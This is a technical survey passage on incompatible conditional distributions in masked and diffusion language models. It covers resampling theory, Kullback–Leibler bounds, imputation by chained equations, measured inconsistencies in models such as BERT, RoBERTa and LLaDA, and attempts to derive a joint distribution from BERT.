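Suppose a program alternately resamples A and B, each of which is "yes" or "no". B always copies A, and A copies B except that it flips the value with probability 0.001. Flips in both directions are equally likely, so the long-run probability of "yes" is 0.5. If the probability of a flip from "yes" to "no" rises to 0.003, the long-run probability of "yes" falls to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003), or 0.25. A change of 0.002 in one conditional probability has therefore halved the long-run probability of "yes". If 0.001 was the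 correct value, the error adds less than 0.001 to the average penalty for predicting A when B is "yes", so a training curve would hardly show it.

Exact copying violates the condition that every conditional is positive, but the result is nearly the same if B fails to copy A one time in a million.

Heckerman and colleagues examine this sensitivity with a bound that Cho and Meyer published in 1999. For a text x with long-run probability π(x) in the true chain and π̃(x) in the learned chain, it reads

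|π̃(x) − π(x)| / π(x) ≤ ½ × ‖E‖ × M

‖E‖ measures the difference between the two chains' transition probabilities. M is the average number of sweeps the true chain takes to reach x from whichever other text takes longest. In the copying example, the chain takes an average of 1,000 sweeps to get from "no" to "yes", so the bound allows the error to grow by a factor of 500. Heckerman and colleagues computed the bound for one state of a six-variable model learned from 790 cases and got ½ × 0.84 × 40 = 16.8, which would allow the learned probability to be almost 18 times the true one. They call the bound "far from tight" in this case, and infer from its form that resampling is most trustworthy when the chain moves quickly between states.

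That condition is hard to meet for language. Changing "New Delhi" into "Buenos Aires" one token at a time means passing through "New Aires" or "Buenos Delhi", and a good model gives both a very low probability. The chain therefore stays near one phrase for a long time, and the share of time it spends near each phrase in the long run depends on the small probabilities of the mixtures. A program may also stop long before the chain approaches its stationary distribution. If the copying example starts at "yes yes" with both flip rates at 0.001, "yes" still has a probability of about 91% after 100 sweeps, compared with 50% in the long run.

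### Each redraw as a projection

Takabatake and Akaho replace the perturbation argument with a geometric one. They treat every joint distribution as a point in a space. For each token i, the distributions that have the network's full conditional for that token form a surface. When the program redraws token i, the current distribution p becomes

p(rest) × q(x_i | rest)

This new distribution lies on the surface for token i. Takabatake and Akaho prove that it is also the nearest point on that surface, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to each point, so each redraw projects the current distribution onto one of the surfaces.

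If the conditionals are compatible, all the surfaces meet at one point, and repeated projection converges to it. If they are incompatible, the surfaces have no common point, so under a fixed visiting order the distribution eventually cycles from surface to surface. In the running example, it alternates between the 90% distribution on the surface for A and the 60% distribution on the surface for B.

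To say where the random-order stationary distribution lies, Takabatake and Akaho introduce the full conditional divergence. For two joint distributions P and Q, it is

FC(P ‖ Q) = the average over positions i of KL(P(x_i | rest) ‖ Q(x_i | rest))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over contexts drawn from P. The full conditional divergence thus compares how well Q predicts each token of a text from P when all the other tokens are visible. Their main theorem states that for any distribution P and the random-order stationary distribution π,

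FC(P ‖ π) ≤ the average over positions i of KL(P(x_i | rest) ‖ q(x_i | rest))

When P is the distribution of the data, the right side is the network's average error in predicting single hidden tokens. The theorem guarantees that the full conditionals of π are, on average, at least as close to the true conditionals as the network's own. Suppose A and B agree in 90% of the data in the running example. The network predicts A perfectly and has an error of 0.226 in predicting B, so the right side is 0.113. The tokens agree 75% of the time in the stationary distribution, so the left side is 0.072.

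To prove the inequality, let π_i be the distribution after redrawing token i from π. The right side minus the left side equals the average of −log(π_i(x) / π(x)) over positions and over texts x drawn from P. By Jensen's inequality, for any x, the average over positions is at least minus the logarithm of the average ratio. Because π is stationary under random redraws, the π_i average to π, so the average ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The difference therefore cannot be negative.

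Takabatake and Akaho tested how close the two sides are in practice. They used 12 yes/no variables, which have only 4,096 joint states, so they could compute the stationary distribution exactly. Half of the data sets came from an Ising model, a grid of variables in which neighbours influence each other, and half from a Bayesian network with 21 links. P was the distribution of the training data.

| Source of the data | Samples | FC(P ‖ π) | Bound |
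|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model | 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0053 |
| Ising model | 100,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Bayesian network | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Bayesian network | 100,000 | 0.0068 | 0.0074 |

The bound was close to the actual value in all four cases, and both fell as the samples grew. Takabatake and Akaho also prove that the stationary distribution converges to the true distribution as the number of samples goes to infinity. The result requires a learning method that can represent every full conditional exactly, a complexity penalty that vanishes with more data, and a true distribution that gives every combination of values a positive probability. This supports the "almost consistent" argument better than perturbation theory did, at least for dependency networks with a fixed number of variables and a growing amount of data.

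### What the bound does not control

A small full conditional divergence does not imply that two joint distributions are close. Takabatake and Akaho show that it is never larger than the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distributions, but it can be far smaller. Consider two distributions over the usual four texts:

| Text (A B) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| yes yes | 0.4995 | 0.2495 |
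| yes no | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| no yes | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| no no | 0.4995 | 0.7495 |

In both P and Q, each token almost always matches the other, so their full conditionals are nearly the same and the full conditional divergence from P to Q is about 0.0002. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.14, more than 700 times as large, because "no no" is three times as likely as "yes yes" under Q, while the two are equally likely under P. If P is the true distribution, a bound of 0.0002 on the full conditional divergence does not rule out Q. The full conditionals carry a lot of information about which tokens fit together and very little about how often each consistent combination occurs. If "yes yes" stands for one kind of answer and "no no" for another, the bound hardly limits how often a resampling program gives each.

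The convergence theorem still holds in such cases because the divergence eventually falls low enough to separate P from Q. The threshold depends on the rarest mixtures. A 100-token text has so many possible combinations that no training set could come near the limit the theorem describes.

The bound also applies only to random order. For a fixed order, Takabatake and Akaho describe their geometric picture as intuition rather than proof.

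To complete a prompt by resampling, a program keeps the prompt's tokens fixed and redraws only the others. Takabatake and Akaho point out that each prompt then has its own stationary distribution, and that these need not be the conditionals of any one joint distribution. In the running example, fixing B at "yes" and redrawing A gives "yes" 90% of the time, but in the joint distribution from random-order resampling, A is "yes" in only 75% of the texts where B is "yes". Takabatake and Akaho regard the mismatch as unimportant for applications that ask a single question. For a language model that answers many prompts, it means no single joint distribution describes all the answers. Accuracy may also be poor after rare prompts, since errors there add little to the average error that training reduces.

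Fixing many variables can make predictions more accurate. In *Mean Field Inference in Dependency Networks*, Lowd and Shamaei compared dependency networks with Bayesian networks learned from the same data, using 12 data sets. The dependency networks were more accurate when the queries supplied more observed values, even though their conditionals may have been inconsistent. This fits the view that the conditionals are most reliable when used in a form close to the one in which they were learned.

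### How many distributions there are

Kuo and Wang (2017), in *Pseudo-Gibbs sampler for discrete conditional distributions*, independently found that each redraw is a projection, and used this to study all the fixed visiting orders. They proved that resampling discrete variables from positive conditionals converges for every order. The conditionals can be so incompatible that each of the d! orders of d variables has a different stationary distribution.

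These distributions fall into groups, one for each cycle of redraws. The orders 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3 are the same cycle, recorded at different points. Kuo and Wang prove that all the distributions in a cycle give each single variable the same probabilities. Each distribution also has exactly the network's conditional for the variable that the program redrew last. Four variables have 24 orders in six cycles, and ten variables have 3,628,800 orders in 362,880 cycles. Distributions in the same cycle can still differ in how the variables depend on each other, as the 90% and 60% in the running example show. Distributions from different cycles may also give single variables different probabilities.

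Kuo and Wang also find that if every pair of conditionals is incompatible, the stationary distributions together have exactly as many free probabilities as the conditionals. In the running example, the full conditionals have four. Each alternating distribution has three, and the two share the probabilities of "yes" for A and for B, which leaves 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Together, the two distributions therefore determine the network's full conditionals, but neither is enough alone.

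When the conditionals are compatible, the order affects only how fast resampling converges, though the difference can be large. *Scan Order in Gibbs Sampling* (He, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) gives a model with n yes/no variables in which each variable can be true only if the one before it is true. Redrawing the variables from first to last reaches the right distribution in about n steps, while random order and the reverse order take about n² steps. A user who chooses a bad order can therefore make up for it with more steps, but when the conditionals are incompatible, the effect of order remains however many steps are run.

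An any-order model allows still more procedures, because a program can hide several tokens and redraw one of them without seeing the rest. *The Gibbs Sampler Revisited from the Perspective of Conditional Modeling* (Kuo and Wang, 2024) explains that mixing such predictions with full conditionals restricts which redrawing orders are valid, even when all the conditionals are compatible. For example, if a program redraws B with A visible and then A with B hidden, the second redraw does not use B, so it destroys any dependence between the tokens that the first created. Redrawing A with B hidden and then B with A visible preserves that dependence.

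### Muré's "optimal compromise"

Random order treats every token alike and avoids a choice among the many fixed orders. Muré (2017), in *Optimal Compromise Between Incompatible Conditional Probability Distributions*, gives another reason to prefer it. Muré calculates the misfit of a joint distribution P by replacing P's conditional for one variable with the given conditional, summing the squared changes in the probabilities, then repeating this for each variable and adding the results. The misfit is zero if P has all the given conditionals.

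If each token in the running example is "yes" half the time and the tokens agree with probability r, redrawing A would change r to 0.9 and redrawing B would change it to 0.6. The misfit is (0.9 − r)² + (0.6 − r)². It is smallest at r = 0.75, the random-order result, where it equals 0.045. At 0.9 or 0.6 it is 0.09. Muré proves more generally, including for continuous variables, that if random-order resampling has a unique stationary distribution, that distribution has the smallest misfit of all permitted compromises.

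Muré permits only distributions whose marginals, the probabilities of all the variables except one, stay the same on average when the program redraws a random variable. When the random-order stationary distribution is unique, every permitted compromise must share its marginals, so the theorem compares it with a rather narrow set of alternatives. Muré gives an example with two yes/no variables in which an unrestricted distribution has a misfit of 1/15 (about 0.067), while the "optimal compromise" has 2/25 (0.08). There, one conditional makes A certain to be 1 when B is 0, while the other makes B certain to be 1 when A is 1. The unrestricted distribution has the lower misfit because it gives less probability to the values on which the conditionals clash. Muré regards this as cheating and requires compatible marginals to prevent it.

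The best value of r also depends on how we measure misfit. If we keep the marginals of the running example but use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to each redrawn distribution, it is about 0.79 instead of 0.75. Neither value is necessarily close to the data. If A and B agree in 90% of the data, then the network's conditional for A is correct and its conditional for B is wrong, and a compromise between them is worse than using the conditional for A alone. Muré's theorem gives a principled way to average conflicting conditionals, but not a way to decide which of them to trust.

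### Missing survey answers

Statisticians face the same problem when they fill in missing survey data. Suppose some people have left out their income, others their age and others their education. A common method called chained equations fits a separate regression for each question, using the answers to the other questions as inputs. A program fills the gaps with initial guesses, then goes through the questions in turn, redrawing the missing answers to each from its regression. After several rounds it saves the completed data set. It repeats the whole process to produce several data sets, so analysts can see how much their conclusions depend on the missing answers.

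Kuo and Wang explain that the method is popular because choosing a sensible regression for each question is easier than choosing a joint distribution for all of them, and because it makes limits on particular answers easier to respect. But regressions that look reasonable separately usually fit no joint distribution. Donald Rubin, a founder of multiple imputation, named the procedure the "potentially incompatible Gibbs sampler", or PIGS.

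Statisticians disagree about how much the order of the questions matters. Kuo and Wang cite 2014 work by Hughes and colleagues, which found that the order almost always has an effect but suggested that it may be negligible in practice. They also cite papers by Chen and colleagues from 2011 and 2013, in which different orders could produce very different joint distributions. For discrete answers with positive conditionals, Kuo and Wang prove that the procedure converges for every order, and that orders that start the same cycle at different points give the same long-run distribution for each single question. An analyst who only wants the share of people with a degree can therefore start the cycle anywhere, but the estimated relationship between education and income may depend on where the cycle stops.

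Repeated resampling can fail to converge when the answers are continuous, such as income. Muré describes a standard statistical model in which every conditional is a proper probability distribution but no joint distribution exists, and the chain never converges. This cannot happen to a masked language model with positive conditionals and a fixed text length, because there are only finitely many possible texts.

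## Measurements of disagreement in trained models

How much the choice of procedure matters depends on how strongly a network's conditionals conflict. Since 2023, several groups have measured this in trained language models and found conflicts in every masked model they tested. In the BERT family, the typical conflict is a factor of about two.

### The rectangle test

In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) applied the four-point condition to five BERT-family networks. They took passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text for research on search engines, and picked two positions in each. For each position, they drew a replacement from the network's fifty most likely tokens. The combinations of original and replacement tokens make four texts, which they treated as the corners of a rectangle.

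Two tokens can be replaced in either order, which gives two routes from the original text to the text with both replacements. The log-ratio for each step is the log-probability of the new token minus that of the old one, given all the other tokens. The gap is the sum of the log-ratios along one route minus the sum along the other, and it is zero when the conditionals are compatible. In the two-token example, the routes differ by a factor of 36, so the gap has a size of log 36, or about 3.6.

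Sana and colleagues tested 300 random rectangles per model. The last column converts each mean gap into a factor:

| Model | Parameters | Mean size of gap | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 0.644 | 1.90 |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 0.798 | 2.22 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 0.705 | 2.02 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 0.735 | 2.09 |
| ModernBERT-base | 150 million | 0.753 | 2.12 |
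| GPT-2 (autoregressive) | 124 million | 0.000 | 1.00 |

A gap of 0.7 means the routes disagree by a factor of e^0.7, or about two. If one route makes the final text ten times as likely as the original, the other makes it about five or twenty times as likely. Small errors in individual predictions can produce this gap. Each rectangle combines four log-ratios, and if each ratio is wrong by 19% in the direction that widens the gap, the errors multiply to a factor of about two.

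The gap for GPT-2 is zero because of how the test computes its log-ratios. GPT-2 cannot predict a hidden token from both sides, so each step uses the log-probability of the whole new text minus that of the whole old text. The log-probability of the intermediate text cancels along either route, leaving that of the last corner minus that of the first. The gap would still be zero if each text's log-probability were replaced by its number of letters. The GPT-2 row is therefore a check on the arithmetic and gives no evidence about how well GPT-2 has learned.

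A masked model would also score zero if a tester first converted it into a joint distribution. Taguchi showed this with small masked networks, using a related measure that is also zero for compatible conditionals. The networks' direct predictions gave clearly non-zero values. When Taguchi built joint distributions from the same networks and computed conditionals from them, the values fell to zero within rounding error. The conversion produces a different model, though, because the new conditionals differ from the ones the network outputs.

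Sana and colleagues found that the gaps in BERT vary widely around the mean and are larger where swapping one token strongly changes the prediction of the other. This makes sense, because if neither prediction depends on the other token, both odds ratios are one and there is no gap. Two random positions in a passage often have little to do with each other, so the averages probably understate the conflict between closely linked words.

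Temperature changes the gaps too, because sampling at temperature T divides every log-ratio by T. At a temperature of 0.2, a gap of 0.7 (a factor of about 2) becomes 3.5 (a factor of about 33).

The measurements by Sana and colleagues support the conclusion that these five networks have incompatible conditionals. The paper describes this incompatibility as a structural consequence of the training objective, but perfect training would give compatible conditionals.

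### The same test on neighbouring words

Young and colleagues had already run an equivalent test on RoBERTa, using pairs of neighbouring words in web text. They hid each pair and had another model, BART, suggest replacements. They kept the cases where the suggestions completed a set of four, such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs". This gave 7,431 sets.

Each set involves eight conditional probabilities. Young and colleagues solved the four-point equation for one of them, using the network's values for the other seven, and compared the solution with the network's own value. The two log-probabilities differed by 0.836 for RoBERTa-base and 0.792 for RoBERTa-large. Each conditional appears once in the equation, so the difference is the same whichever one they solve for, and it equals the size of the rectangle gap. The two studies therefore measured the same quantity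 on different texts and got similar values.

Some of the solutions were greater than one, so no probability could have made the conditionals consistent in those cases. The same happens in the two-token example, where the probability that B is "yes" when A is "yes" would have to be 0.6 × 36 = 21.6 to fit the other seven conditionals.

Young and colleagues call their way of collecting the sets "somewhat unprincipled" and expect other choices to change the numbers. For instance, BART's suggestions are words that fit the context, and a set of rarer words might give larger gaps.

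### Different answers to the same question

A twofold difference in probability may not change what a user sees. To find out how often conflicts change an answer, Young and colleagues gave UL2-20B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering school, university and professional subjects. UL2-20B has 20 billion parameters and can fill each gap with a phrase of any length.

The simplest way to ask a question is to put a gap after it. Young and colleagues also hid the last few tokens of the question, or several phrases inside it. They then supplied the hidden tokens as the start of the model's output, so the model had the whole question before it predicted the answer. Because the known text is the same each time, a single joint distribution would give any given answer the same probability whichever pattern was used.

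Two patterns led to different answers for 14% of the questions on average, and for as many as 20% across the three benchmarks in the study. Adding more patterns, up to ten, raised the share of questions with some disagreement, but that share levelled off below 100%.

Young and colleagues measured the 14% only on MMLU subjects where the plain pattern got more than 40% of the answers right, and they chose the other patterns for their accuracy on validation questions. Disagreement may well be more common in harder subjects, where the leading answers are likely to have similar probabilities.

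### Combining the conflicting predictions

Young and colleagues then used the disagreement to improve accuracy, with a method they call Ensemble of Conditionals. The method runs the question through the model under several patterns and picks the answer with the highest probability under any of them. If one pattern's best answer is C with probability 0.5 and another's is D with probability 0.7, the method picks D. In pilot runs, this worked better than averaging the probabilities.

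The method often improved accuracy considerably on all three benchmarks, for both UL2-20B and T5-11B, an earlier model of the same type. Using more patterns tended to help more. The conflicting predictions therefore contain information that the plain pattern misses. Young and colleagues suggest that different patterns may draw on different knowledge from training. The gain could also have a simpler cause, since combining several predictions helps whenever their errors are partly independent.

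The ensemble's scores can rank answers, but they don't form a joint probability distribution. In the two-token example, taking the higher probability from the two filling orders gives 0.45 each for "yes yes" and "no no" and 0.20 each for the two mixed texts, for a total of 1.30. The ensemble is also one more procedure that can get a different answer from the same network.

### Two orders for the same pair of words

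The rectangle test uses only full conditionals. Wagner and colleagues also hid two neighbouring words and computed the probability of the true pair in both orders, left word first and right word first. They defined the discrepancy as the left-first log-probability minus the right-first log-probability.

Adding the order test's discrepancies at two opposite corners of a rectangle and subtracting those at the other two gives the rectangle gap, up to its sign, because the predictions with both tokens hidden cancel. In the two-token example, the discrepancy is log(0.30 / 0.45) = −0.41 for "yes yes" and "no no", and log(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.39 for the mixed texts. The combination is −0.41 − 0.41 − 1.39 − 1.39, or about −3.6. A rectangle gap of 0.7 therefore requires discrepancies that average at least 0.175 in size over the four corners. Discrepancies can occur without a rectangle gap, however, because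 only the order test can detect a clash between the full conditionals and the predictions made when both tokens are hidden.

Wagner and colleagues tested seven masked models and eleven autoregressive ones on text from Wikipedia and from about 2,000 news articles published after the models' training data ended. For RoBERTa, they had more than 200,000 word pairs from Wikipedia and 85,000 from the news articles.

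A Wilcoxon test checked whether the discrepancies were symmetric around zero. All 18 models failed the test on Wikipedia and 16 failed it on the news. The exceptions were one size of Flan-T5 and one of Llama 2-Chat.

Passing this test is weak evidence of compatibility. A model whose two orders differed by a factor of ten on every pair would pass if each order gave the higher value equally often. Failing it does not necessarily mean that one order has a large advantage, because with so many pairs even a slight bias is statistically significant. The spread of the discrepancies is more informative here than the test result. The masked models had median discrepancies close to zero but a wide spread, so their two orders often disagreed on individual pairs with little overall bias.

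In another test, on 10,000 artificial sentences, most of them meaningless, the discrepancies varied more than on real text, and the masked models' median discrepancies were further from zero. This fits the expectation that conditional distributions conflict most in contexts unlike the training data.

Wagner and colleagues also looked for signs of which order to trust. The order whose first prediction was more certain and whose second was less certain tended to give the true words a higher probability. But in the two-token example, choosing the order this way would mean filling A first, which is the less accurate order if the tokens agree in 90% of the data.

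### Autoregressive models as gap-fillers

The eleven autoregressive models in the study were versions of Flan-T5, Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat. Wagner and colleagues prompted them to fill gaps in passages where one symbol marked the word to fill in and another marked "corrupted" words to ignore. In place of a masked model's prediction, they used the probability that the model would answer with the true word. The median discrepancies for these models were further from zero than those for the masked models.

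This is consistent with the chain-rule argument that an autoregressive model always has one joint distribution. That distribution covers token strings, and each prompt with its answer is a separate string. Comparing two filling orders takes four prompts, and the laws of probability don't constrain how the answers to different prompts relate. The four answers conflict only if we read them all as statements about the passage inside the prompts. The chain rule therefore guarantees consistency only for the text the model generates, not for what its answers to different prompts imply about another text.

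Part of the conflict may come from models that handled the task badly. The Llama 2-Chat models usually stopped after one word, as instructed, but they ranked the true words much lower than the other models did. Wagner and colleagues also ran all the autoregressive models with their parameters rounded to four bits, which may have added errors.

### One text in two directions

Taguchi extended the comparison of orders from word pairs to whole passages. The measure is

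σ(x) = [log P(x, left to right) − log P(x, right to left)] / L

Both terms are log-probabilities of the same L-token text x and differ only in the order in which the tokens are filled in. If A is the left token in the two-token example, "yes yes" has probability 0.30 from left to right and 0.45 from right to left, so its σ is (log 0.30 − log 0.45) / 2, or about −0.20 per token. For "yes no", the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.05, so σ is about +0.69.

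Taguchi scored 1,000 passages with BERT-base and LLaDA-8B. The passages came in five sets of 200, each named after the language model that wrote it. The median values per token were:

| Set of passages | BERT-base | LLaDA-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Opus46 | −0.124 | +0.057 |
| GPT54 | −0.017 | +0.075 |
| GPT56 | +0.086 | +0.109 |
| Gemini31 | −0.119 | +0.016 |
| Fable5 | −0.038 | +0.055 |

Differences per token add up, so a difference of +0.057 per token makes the left-to-right probability of a 100-token text about 300 times the right-to-left one. On four of the five sets, the two networks' medians have opposite signs for the same texts, so the sign must depend at least partly on the network.

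The BERT column needs some caution because most of the contexts used in scoring are unlike anything in BERT's training. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT with about 15% of the tokens hidden, but scoring a text in either direction starts with all of them hidden and ends with one. Taguchi checked that BERT's scores did not collapse to a single value when the sentences of a passage were in different orders, but this does not show that the scores were accurate. LLaDA was trained at every hiding rate, so its column is better evidence of conflict between predictions that the network learned to make.

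### Why σ is not an amount of incompatibility

A non-zero σ proves incompatibility, unless it comes from rounding error, because compatible conditionals give every order the same probability. But as Taguchi writes, a single non-zero value "is not an amount of anything", so its size does not measure how incompatible the network is.

Averaging over many texts does not solve the problem. Kim proves that, for texts drawn from the data distribution, an order's average penalty equals the unavoidable uncertainty in the data plus the errors of the conditionals that the order uses. The uncertainty cancels when we subtract one order's average from the other's, so the average of σ is the right-to-left error minus the left-to-right error, divided by the length. It shows which direction is more accurate and is zero whenever the two errors are equal.

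In the two-token example, suppose the tokens agree in 90% of the data. The right-to-left order is then exact and the left-to-right order has an error of 0.226, so σ averages −0.113. If the tokens agree in 77% of the data instead, the same network, with the same incompatible conditionals, has an average σ of almost exactly zero.

Kim shows that the log-ratio between any two orders is a sum of local gaps, one for each swap of neighbouring steps that turns the first order into the second. Large positive and negative gaps can cancel and leave a small total. Longer texts allow more cancellation because reordering them can take more swaps. Reversing the order for 100 tokens takes 4,950.

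Kim shows that if the texts come from one of the two orders instead of from the data, the average log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the two orders. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the orders agree on every text. In the two-token example, it is 0.31 for texts generated with A first and, with the sign of the log-ratio reversed, 0.23 for texts generated with B first. This average measures disagreement only between those two orders, and it depends on which of them generates the texts.

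In Taguchi's small networks, how much incompatibility changes with width depends on how it is measured. The networks predict sequences of six symbols from an alphabet of four, so a computer can list all 4,096 sequences. Taguchi trained masked networks of five widths and measured incompatibility in two ways. The first was the average size of σ, which stayed between 0.21 and 0.25. The second was how different repeated resampling looks forwards and backwards in time. With compatible conditionals, it would look the same in both directions. This difference was 3.5 times as large for the widest network as for the narrowest.

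### Whether scale removes the disagreement

The measurements show no clear trend in disagreement as networks get larger, even though larger networks usually predict better and perfect predictions would be compatible. The rectangle gap grew from the base to the large version of both BERT and RoBERTa in the tests by Sana and colleagues, but shrank slightly for RoBERTa in the test by Young and colleagues. Sana and colleagues drew replacement words from each network's own predictions, so the two sizes were not tested on the same rectangles.

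Wagner and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how model size affects consistency. Their abstract states that larger masked models are more consistent and larger autoregressive models are less consistent. Their main regression shows the spread of discrepancies rising with size, with no significant difference between the two types of model. Their discussion reports a significant trend only for Flan-T5 and describes it as negative, although the coefficients in their appendix are positive. Their 18 models from six families are probably too few to resolve the question.

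A cleaner experiment would vary size and keep everything else the same, as *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) did for autoregressive models. The paper compares 27 GPT-2 models trained on the same neuroscience papers, in three sizes, with forward, backward or shuffled token order and three random starting points for each combination. In theory, all the orders allow the same probabilities, but the paper reports discrepancies in practice. Each network's conditional distributions are compatible with one another, so the discrepancies are between separately trained networks. A similar series of masked models could show whether conflicts within a single network are smaller in larger models. The largest masked model in the studies above has 20 billion parameters, but the tests on it counted changed answers instead of measuring gaps in probability.

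### Large diffusion models and the contexts they meet

Most of these measurements come from older models that people rarely use for generation, although diffusion language models generate text from the conditionals being tested. Taguchi's study of LLaDA-8B is one exception. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) is another, and compares orders on a newer model, LLaDA-2.1-mini. It scores fixed continuations of 128 tokens from left to right, from right to left and in random order, revealing one token at a time. The order varies only within blocks of 32 tokens, so the comparison misses any conflict between orders that mix tokens from different blocks.

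Even a large conflict doesn't affect users if it involves contexts that never come up. A program that always fills from left to right never uses the right-to-left predictions, so its output doesn't depend on whether the two agree. Many rectangles also include a text with an odd mixture of words that a sampler would rarely produce.

Researchers disagree about which contexts diffusion models receive in practice. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that LLaDA fills in text mostly from left to right, with reversals of only one or two tokens, while another model, Dream, uses a more flexible order. The paper suggests that LLaDA's order arises because its sampler picks the most confident predictions, which are usually for the words right after the text so far. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the opposite ranking on programming problems, with Dream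 generally closer to left-to-right order than LLaDA. The contexts may therefore depend on the task and the sampler's settings as well as the network.

The same paper gives some idea of how much order matters for results. It uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and reports the percentage each model solves under three rules for choosing which gap to fill next:

| Rule | SDAR 8B | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B |
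|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 75.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Lowest entropy | 77.4 | 45.7 | 50.6 |
| Largest margin over the second choice | 71.3 | 43.3 | 45.7 |

With Dream, strict left-to-right filling solved 52.4% of the problems, only one problem more than the best of the three rules. The gap among the three rules was larger, at ten problems for both SDAR and Dream. These differences may come from the sampler's preference for likely tokens as well as from incompatibility.

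To separate the two causes, a tester could measure the local gaps at the partly filled texts that a sampler produces and check whether larger gaps go with larger changes in the output. Kim proposes tests of this kind but reports no results from them. The tests need only a network's output probabilities and no retraining, though Kim warns that they may take a lot of computation for large models and long texts.

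## Experiments that derive one distribution from a masked model

No joint distribution matches all of BERT's conditionals, but researchers still want a joint distribution so they can generate sentences, compare their probabilities and describe what BERT has learned. Since 2019, they have proposed several ways to derive one from the conditionals, and these methods give different distributions even for two tokens.

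### BERT as a Markov random field

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, described BERT as a Markov random field. Such a model gives every text a positive weight, usually a product of factors, and divides it by the total weight of all texts to get a probability. Wang and Cho used one factor per position. To compute the factor for position t, a program hides the token there, runs BERT and takes the exponential of its score for that token. If s_t(x) is this score, the probability of a text x is

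P(x) = exp(s_1(x) + s_2(x) + … + s_L(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all texts of length L.

This is a proper joint distribution. Wang and Cho made the mistake when they derived its conditionals. They kept the factor for position t and cancelled all the others, which left the softmax of BERT's scores at that position. That is BERT's own full conditional, so if the derivation were right, BERT's conditionals would all come from one joint distribution. But the other factors cancel only if they don't depend on x_t, and they do, because x_t is part of the input whenever BERT scores another position.

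In the two-token example, the probability of matching the other token is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. Multiplying these conditionals gives each of the two texts in which the tokens agree a weight of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and each of the other two a weight of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. After normalisation, the tokens agree with probability 1.08 / 1.16, or 93%, which is higher than either conditional gives.

The product overshoots because it includes the link between A and B twice, once in each factor. This happens even when the conditionals are compatible. If both matching probabilities were 0.9, A and B would agree 90% of the time under the correct joint distribution, but almost 99% of the time under the product. Torroba Hennigen and Kim give a more extreme example, in which one of four two-token texts has probability 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. When the second token has its rarer value, the first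 token's two values are equally likely, but the product gives one of them a probability of only 2%.

Cho published a correction in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*, withdrawing the claim that BERT is a Markov random field and taking sole responsibility for the error. Three colleagues at New York University, Chandel, Joseph and Ranganath, had pointed it out. Cho added that BERT's outputs are still conditional distributions, though there may be no joint distribution they can be derived from.

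The correction did not affect the paper's generated sentences, because Wang and Cho had not sampled from their formula. They started with a fully masked text and repeatedly redrew randomly chosen tokens from BERT's conditionals, choosing each time from the 100 most likely. Human raters gave the sentences from BERT-base an average of 2.65 out of 4 for fluency, compared with 2.80 for GPT, an autoregressive model of about the same size, but BERT's sentences were more varied. These results are evidence about resampling, which gives 75% agreement in the two-token example, not about the product, which gives 93%.

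### Sampling from the product

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis-Hastings*, kept the product and changed the sampling procedure. Redrawing a token from the product's true conditional would mean scoring the text with every word in the vocabulary in that position. They used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm instead, which makes a cheap proposal and sometimes rejects it:

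1. Hide one token and draw a replacement from BERT's conditional.
2. Compute the weight of the old text and of the new one.
3. Accept the new text x′ with probability min(1, [w(x′) × q(x | x′)] / [w(x) × q(x′ | x)]), where w is the weight and q is the probability of proposing that change. Otherwise keep the old text.

Suppose the two-token text is "yes yes" and the program proposes changing A to "no", which would lower the weight from 0.54 to 0.04. It proposes this change with probability 0.1 and would propose the reverse with probability 0.9, so it accepts with probability (0.04 × 0.9) / (0.54 × 0.1), or two thirds. It accepts a change of B to "no" with probability one ninth. It always accepts changes that make the tokens agree, and the rejections raise the long-run agreement from 75% to 93%.

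The algorithm doesn't require Z, but it is slow. Computing the weight takes one pass through the network per token, so the number of passes in a sweep over a text grows with the square of the text's length.

Goyal and colleagues tested two versions of the weight. One multiplies probabilities, as in the example, and the other adds BERT's raw scores, as in Wang and Cho's formula. Adding the same number to all the raw scores for a gap changes the text's weight in the second version but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so training doesn't determine that number. Two networks with identical conditionals can therefore define different raw-score distributions.

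Both versions of Metropolis–Hastings produced better text than plain resampling. In German-to-English translation with a masked translation model, plain resampling scored 9.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the version that multiplies probabilities scored 24.7. Three raters also scored the coherence of free text from BERT-base out of 4. Plain resampling averaged 1.23, the probability version 1.6 and the raw version 2.05.

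Much of the translation gap came from drawing unlikely words. When Goyal and colleagues limited each draw to the most likely words that together had 80% of the probability, plain resampling reached 23.6 and Metropolis–Hastings 27.2. But the text then changed in only about one step in twenty, so neither chain explored many translations.

Goyal and colleagues also found that both versions give very high weights to strings of full stops. They leave open whether this is a flaw in the weights or masked training itself makes such strings too probable.

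### Resampling as BERT's prior

Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) returned to plain resampling in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*. In serial reproduction, a method from psychology, people pass a message along a chain, as in the game of Telephone, and it drifts towards what they expect others to say. By analogy, the researchers treat the stationary distribution of random-order resampling as BERT's "prior" over sentences.

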